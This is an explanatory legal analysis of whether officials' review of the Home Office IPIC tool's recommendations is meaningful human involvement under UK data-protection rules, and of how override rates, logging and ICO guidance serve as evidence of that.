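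However, a nudge doesn't take away an official's authority to reject a recommendation. An official who reads the file, considers the recommendation and accepts it has been meaningfully involved, however easy the software made it to accept. The design is better evidence of what officials are likely to do than of what they did in a particular case. Privacy International's argument would be much stronger with records showing that officials accepted recommendations without opening the files. For the tagging reviews, the staffing figures are evidence against this, since officials had nearly two hours per review.

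The point in the Home Office's defence of IPIC that could matter most legally is that the tool only recommends which cases to prioritise. The rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions with a significant effect, but sorting cases can have one. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), for example, counts a hospital system that ranks incoming patients by urgency as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved. Moving an immigration file up a list may have a much smaller effect, unless it leads directly to enforcement.

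The ICO's 2024 ruling on IPIC concerned only freedom of information, so it did not settle whether officials' reviews were meaningful. Privacy International reports no decision on the 2025 complaint.

The complaint also predates the new British rules. The ICO says the 2025 Act clarified what counts as human involvement without changing its earlier position, so the test should be much the same under either law. The legal consequences differ, because the old law prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. Several of the group's other claims, such as that the Home Office told migrants too little and kept some data too long, could succeed even if officials had studied every file.

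### Override rates as legal evidence

None of these rules sets a minimum override rate. The ICO's 2019 advice came closest to treating a low rate as evidence that decisions are solely automated. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, and the organisation can respond by showing that its reviewers assessed the outputs.

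The 2019 advice adds that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override. An organisation could give its staff full formal authority and still fail to meet this requirement if those staff expected to be blamed whenever an override went wrong.

The audit toolkit's advice to log overrides and the reasons for them could make the override rate harder to interpret. If reviewers have to write reasons only when they override, overriding takes more effort than accepting, as it does in IPIC. A log of overrides also leaves out how many recommendations people could have overridden. Elsewhere, the toolkit recommends logging review decisions and what the reviewer considered, which would cover acceptances too. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information, much like planting errors.

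A high override rate is only a limited defence against a claim that a decision was automated. If reviewers reject 20 recommendations in 100, they evidently have the authority to do so and sometimes use it. But the person making the claim will usually be the subject of one of the other 80, and the 20 overrides don't show that anyone read her file. The organisation needs a record of her own case that shows, for example, which documents the reviewer opened and why he agreed with the software.
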